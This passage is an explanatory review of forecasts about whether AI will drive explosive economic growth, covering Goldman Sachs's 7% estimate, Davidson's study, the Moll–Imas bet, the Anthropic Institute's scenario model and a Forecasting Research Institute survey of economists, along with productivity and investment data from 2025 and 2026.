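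Research also depends on inputs other than researchers' work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that limited computing power for experiments or limited data for training could slow progress in software. Jones adds that an AI system that needs a larger particle collider to test its theories will have to wait for one, just as human researchers would. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a model of AI research, the time needed to develop each new system limits how fast improvements can compound, and increasing difficulty can end a period of acceleration.

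Even forecasters who take the loop seriously are unsure about it. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives improvements in software about a 50% chance of keeping AI progress accelerating on their own. The figure is 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These odds are for AI progress, which has to spread through the economy before it affects GDP. The Anthropic Institute finds that research effects on growth are small by 2030.

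### How likely, and how soon

In 2021, Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at 10% or more, with an unstable central estimate of about 25%. He reached the 10% by multiplying a chance of over 30% that human-level AI arrives in time by a chance of over a third that it then leads to explosive growth. Anyone who is now confident that such AI will arrive in the next few decades would get a probability of at least a third from the same reasoning. His central estimate for stagnation was about 40%, because population growth is slowing and ideas are getting harder to find.

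Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against confidence in that number because it comes from applying growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* likewise calls their review and Davidson's study useful thought experiments with a limited method.

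In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Ben Moll and Alex Imas object mainly to the timing. They accept that AI's abilities are exploding and that this can lead to explosive economic growth in a textbook growth model. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a reasonable baseline. Even growth of 4.7% a year would double output in 15 years, while 16.6% would multiply it by ten.

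They argue that double-digit growth would require five assumptions to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of shifting to personal services, scarce physical goods and other things that still need people.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
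- AI automates research and makes technology grow explosively.

The assumption about spending applies the bottleneck argument to consumer demand, and it is a serious problem for any forecast that relies on partial automation. The assumption about research seems too strict. GATE produces double-digit growth without it, and Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, though automating research alone might not. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so they could be right about the next 15 years without contradicting Davidson.

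Moll has bet on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms, agreed in August. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 in total that US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it will not. The bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%. Growth counts only if it takes output per person 15% above its previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not qualify, and AI systems do not count as people. The threshold is half of Davidson's and applies to a single country. Moll and Ho would win even if growth reached 10% a year, which is at least twice the baseline that Moll and Imas suggest.

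## How AI forecasters read the estimate, and what the data show so far

When people who expect AI to transform the economy discuss Goldman's estimate by name, they mostly ask what kind of AI it describes and how it compares with other forecasts. They rarely dispute Goldman's arithmetic.

### Where forecasters place the 7%

The economist Tom Cunningham reads Goldman's estimate as one of many that treat AI as a one-time shock. In 12 of the 14 forecasts he compiled, AI adds less than three percentage points a year to growth. In the other two, growth reaches about 18% and 30% a year. Both come from models in which AI eventually does nearly all work, one by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh and the other, called GATE, by Epoch AI. Cunningham finds it hard to reconcile modest growth with the belief that artificial general intelligence is imminent.

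Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, as saying he does not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Erdil thinks growth that fast will take longer to arrive, and he allows that the model could be wrong.

A second reading is that Goldman's number applies to AI as it was in 2023 and not to AI that can do most work. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) come close to this reading in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, where they group the estimate with others that banks and consultancies published in 2023 and put models of growth under artificial general intelligence in a separate class. The best support for this reading is that Goldman's economists capped the difficulty of the tasks AI could do and left artificial general intelligence out of their baseline forecast.

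AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) instead presents Goldman as the optimist in a dispute over institutional friction, meaning the regulation, licensing, liability and inertia that slow adoption. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, are on the other side, with models that barely reach 0.5 points a year. The article's main example is medical imaging. AI reads scans more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to use it must deal with device rules, malpractice law and insurance codes. Optimists reply that if AI is profitable, investors will pay for it and the rules will adapt.

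That contrast makes Goldman's economists sound more confident about institutions than they are. Their ten-year period starts only once half of businesses have adopted AI, so slow regulators would delay the 1.5-point boost without shrinking it. The estimate would be too high only if barriers lasted.

Some criticism that seems to be about the 7% estimate has other targets. *AI #72*, a 2024 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, attacks a Goldman report on AI spending, but the complaint is with Jim Covello, the bank's head of stock research. Covello, who was far more skeptical about AI than Briggs, said it often failed at basic summaries, while Mowshowitz was regularly using it to analyze research papers. Mowshowitz also criticizes economists in general, saying their projections leave out even what AI can already do.

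In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) also writes about economists in general, and traces their disagreement with AI optimists to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. His example is a paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

### Both kinds of forecast in one model

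Charles Jones also helped write *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, as did Korinek, who has written several of the main papers on explosive growth. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the Claude models, published it in September 2026. The paper runs three scenarios for the US economy through a single model, so the differences in growth come from the assumptions about AI, not the method.

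In the model, the gain in total factor productivity is roughly:

gain ≈ labor's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × share of those done with AI × gain per task

Labor's share is 0.6. In the middle scenario, AI can affect 30% of tasks and does 40% of those. The gain on each is 0.45 in logarithms, or 57% more output for the same effort. The result is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45, or about 3%. Businesses then add capital, which brings the rise in GDP to 8.3%.

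| United States, start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces labor | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
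| Labor's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Each of the first three assumptions is only two and a half to three times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. But the model multiplies them, so the productivity gain is about 20 times as large.

Korinek and colleagues match the middle scenario to Goldman's 1.5 points a year, but the two differ in size and timing. In the scenario, AI adds about two points a year between mid-2026 and 2030, and growth is still rising at the end, whereas Goldman's boost stays constant for ten years. They compare the extreme scenario with GATE and with a model of AI progress that Davidson published in 2023, though growth in that scenario is about half of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

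The model also leaves out two of the main routes to explosive growth. AI affects only cognitive work, so there are no gains from robots, which is largely why the scenarios stop at 2030. And although AI speeds up research, the discoveries do not improve AI or automate more tasks. Research adds well under 1% to productivity in every scenario, and Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound. But the model also leaves out an effect that could lower growth, since people who lose their jobs may spend less and drag down the rest of the economy.

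The authors attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The values for 2030 are assumptions, and some of the starting values come from data on how people use Claude. The paper therefore shows what someone has to believe about AI to expect growth of 2%, 5% or 15%, but it does not help in judging which is most likely.

### What economists and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for probabilities. This Forecasting Research Institute survey covered 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast US growth twice, first as they expected it to be and then assuming that AI makes rapid progress by 2030.

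In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can work in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people do today. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14% chance.

| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
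|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' 2.5% is slightly above Goldman's forecast of 2.1% for the same years. Even in the rapid scenario, which assumes something close to the first premise of explosive growth, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s. The median economist's 90th-percentile forecast was 7%. The 90th percentile of the AI experts' combined forecasts reached 10%, the highest value the analysis allowed, and some individual forecasts were well above that.

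The Forecasting Research Institute's results summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists several reasons the economists gave for expecting modest growth. Earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity. Power plants and data centers are slow to build, the population is aging, and trade wars could offset some of the gains. Several economists noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. The respondents with the highest forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these factors.

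Cunningham argues that forecasters disagree mostly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues find that the experts they surveyed disagree more about how very capable AI would affect the economy. Their test is more direct, because they asked each expert about the same levels of AI progress. Cunningham could still be right about published estimates, where each team assumes a different kind of AI.

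Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, and the researchers classed just two of the 69 economists as well known. Open Philanthropy, which published Davidson's study, paid for the survey, and two of the researchers, Basil Halperin and Phil Trammell, have also written papers on explosive growth, so the design seems unlikely to favor low forecasts.

Forecasts can depend as much on how a question is worded as on who answers it. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults how capable AI would be by 2030, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. In the model, the median answers raise GDP by about 8%, close to the middle scenario. Yet when Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly for a growth rate, the median answer was 2.4%. The two samples differ, but perhaps many people expect a great deal from AI without working out what that would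 mean for GDP.

### Growth from building data centers

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Companies' spending on chips, data centers and power counts as investment whether or not the AI turns out to be useful. Businesses that use AI may also produce more with the same workers. Goldman's 7% estimate covers only the second effect.

The argument about 2025 was mostly over how much AI investment added to US growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software, about 4% of the economy, accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of the year. Audience Intelligence cites this figure as a sign of how concentrated growth had become. Hatzius, by contrast, put AI's contribution to US growth in 2025 at "basically zero" because most of the money went overseas, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI boosted US economy by 'basically zero' in 2025*.

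Imports explain much of the gap between the two figures. If a company buys $100 million of chips from Taiwan, US investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and GDP doesn't change because imports are subtracted when calculating it. If the company pays a US builder $100 million for a data center, GDP rises by up to the full amount. Furman's share counts the investment before subtracting imports.

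Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* disputes Goldman's conclusion, listing as a myth the idea that AI is not a major contributor to US growth. Goldman's own economists had expected a moderate boost in 2025 as spending broadened from chips to data centers and servers, according to a note quoted in Slashdot's *Goldman Sachs* (2025).

They have also argued that official statistics miss part of AI's contribution. National accounts treat many chips as parts of other products and count them only when someone buys the final product. According to Fortune (2025), Goldman's Elsie Peng, Briggs and a colleague calculated that AI had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, most of it missing from the official figures. That is only about half a percent of a year's US output, spread over almost three years.

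By October 2026, Hatzius thought the boost to growth from AI investment was about to peak. Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spend $500 billion on data centers two years in a row, the second year's spending keeps GDP up but adds nothing to its growth. The peak had not yet shown up in the GDP figures. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and Axios linked the government's upward revision to the AI build-out and consumer spending.

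### Growth from using AI

Productivity is a better measure of whether AI is helping businesses produce more, and its recent growth has been good but not extraordinary. Goldman Sachs estimated in October 2025 that US output per hour had grown by 2% a year over the previous five years, compared with about 1.5% before the pandemic. Technology and related sectors, such as research and engineering, contributed far more than others.

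Those are the sectors where AI use is most common, but the timing is wrong for AI to be the main cause. Morningstar points out that productivity growth picked up well before most businesses used AI, and suggests that a shortage of workers may have led companies to invest in labor-saving technology. Growth has not sped up since then. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had grown 2.1% from a year earlier, a rate at the low end of the range for the past two years.

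Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman's economists found no link between AI and productivity across the whole economy, but gains of about 30% in two kinds of work. Both findings can be true because those uses may be a small share of all work. If they made up 2%, for example, a 30% gain would produce a one-time rise of only 0.6% in total output per hour. In July 2026, Peng was still using the computer boom as her guide to when larger gains might come (Fortune, 2026).

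### Why modest growth fits both forecasts

The figures that Korinek and colleagues use for mid-2026 imply that AI's effect on productivity should still be small. They estimate that AI can affect about 14% of US work and that people use it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. Even with a gain of 35% to 57% on each task, their formula gives an increase in total factor productivity of only 0.25% to 0.4%. Spread over the time since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, that is about 0.1 percentage points a year, too little to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity.

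All three of their scenarios start from roughly this point and differ little until after 2027. Weak data in 2026 are therefore consistent with both the modest scenario and the extreme one. They also fit Goldman's baseline forecast of no measurable effect on US GDP before 2027. Goldman's ten-year period begins once half of firms use AI, and Korinek and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey from late 2025 in which only 18% of US firms did.

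Growth figures from the end of the decade will be more informative, but they may not settle the argument. If the US economy were still growing by about 2% a year in 2030, the extreme scenario would be wrong. Davidson's forecast could still be right, because it covers the whole century, and so could Goldman's, because its ten-year period might not have started.

A May 2026 article in AI Frontiers judged that the skeptics had the stronger case so far, but added that forecasts of explosive growth concern where trends lead, not 2026. Other evidence could come sooner. The article recommends watching whether AI spreads into heavily regulated fields such as health care, which would show that institutional barriers are weakening. For explosive growth, the sign to look for is research output that rises with spending on computing power instead of with the number of researchers.
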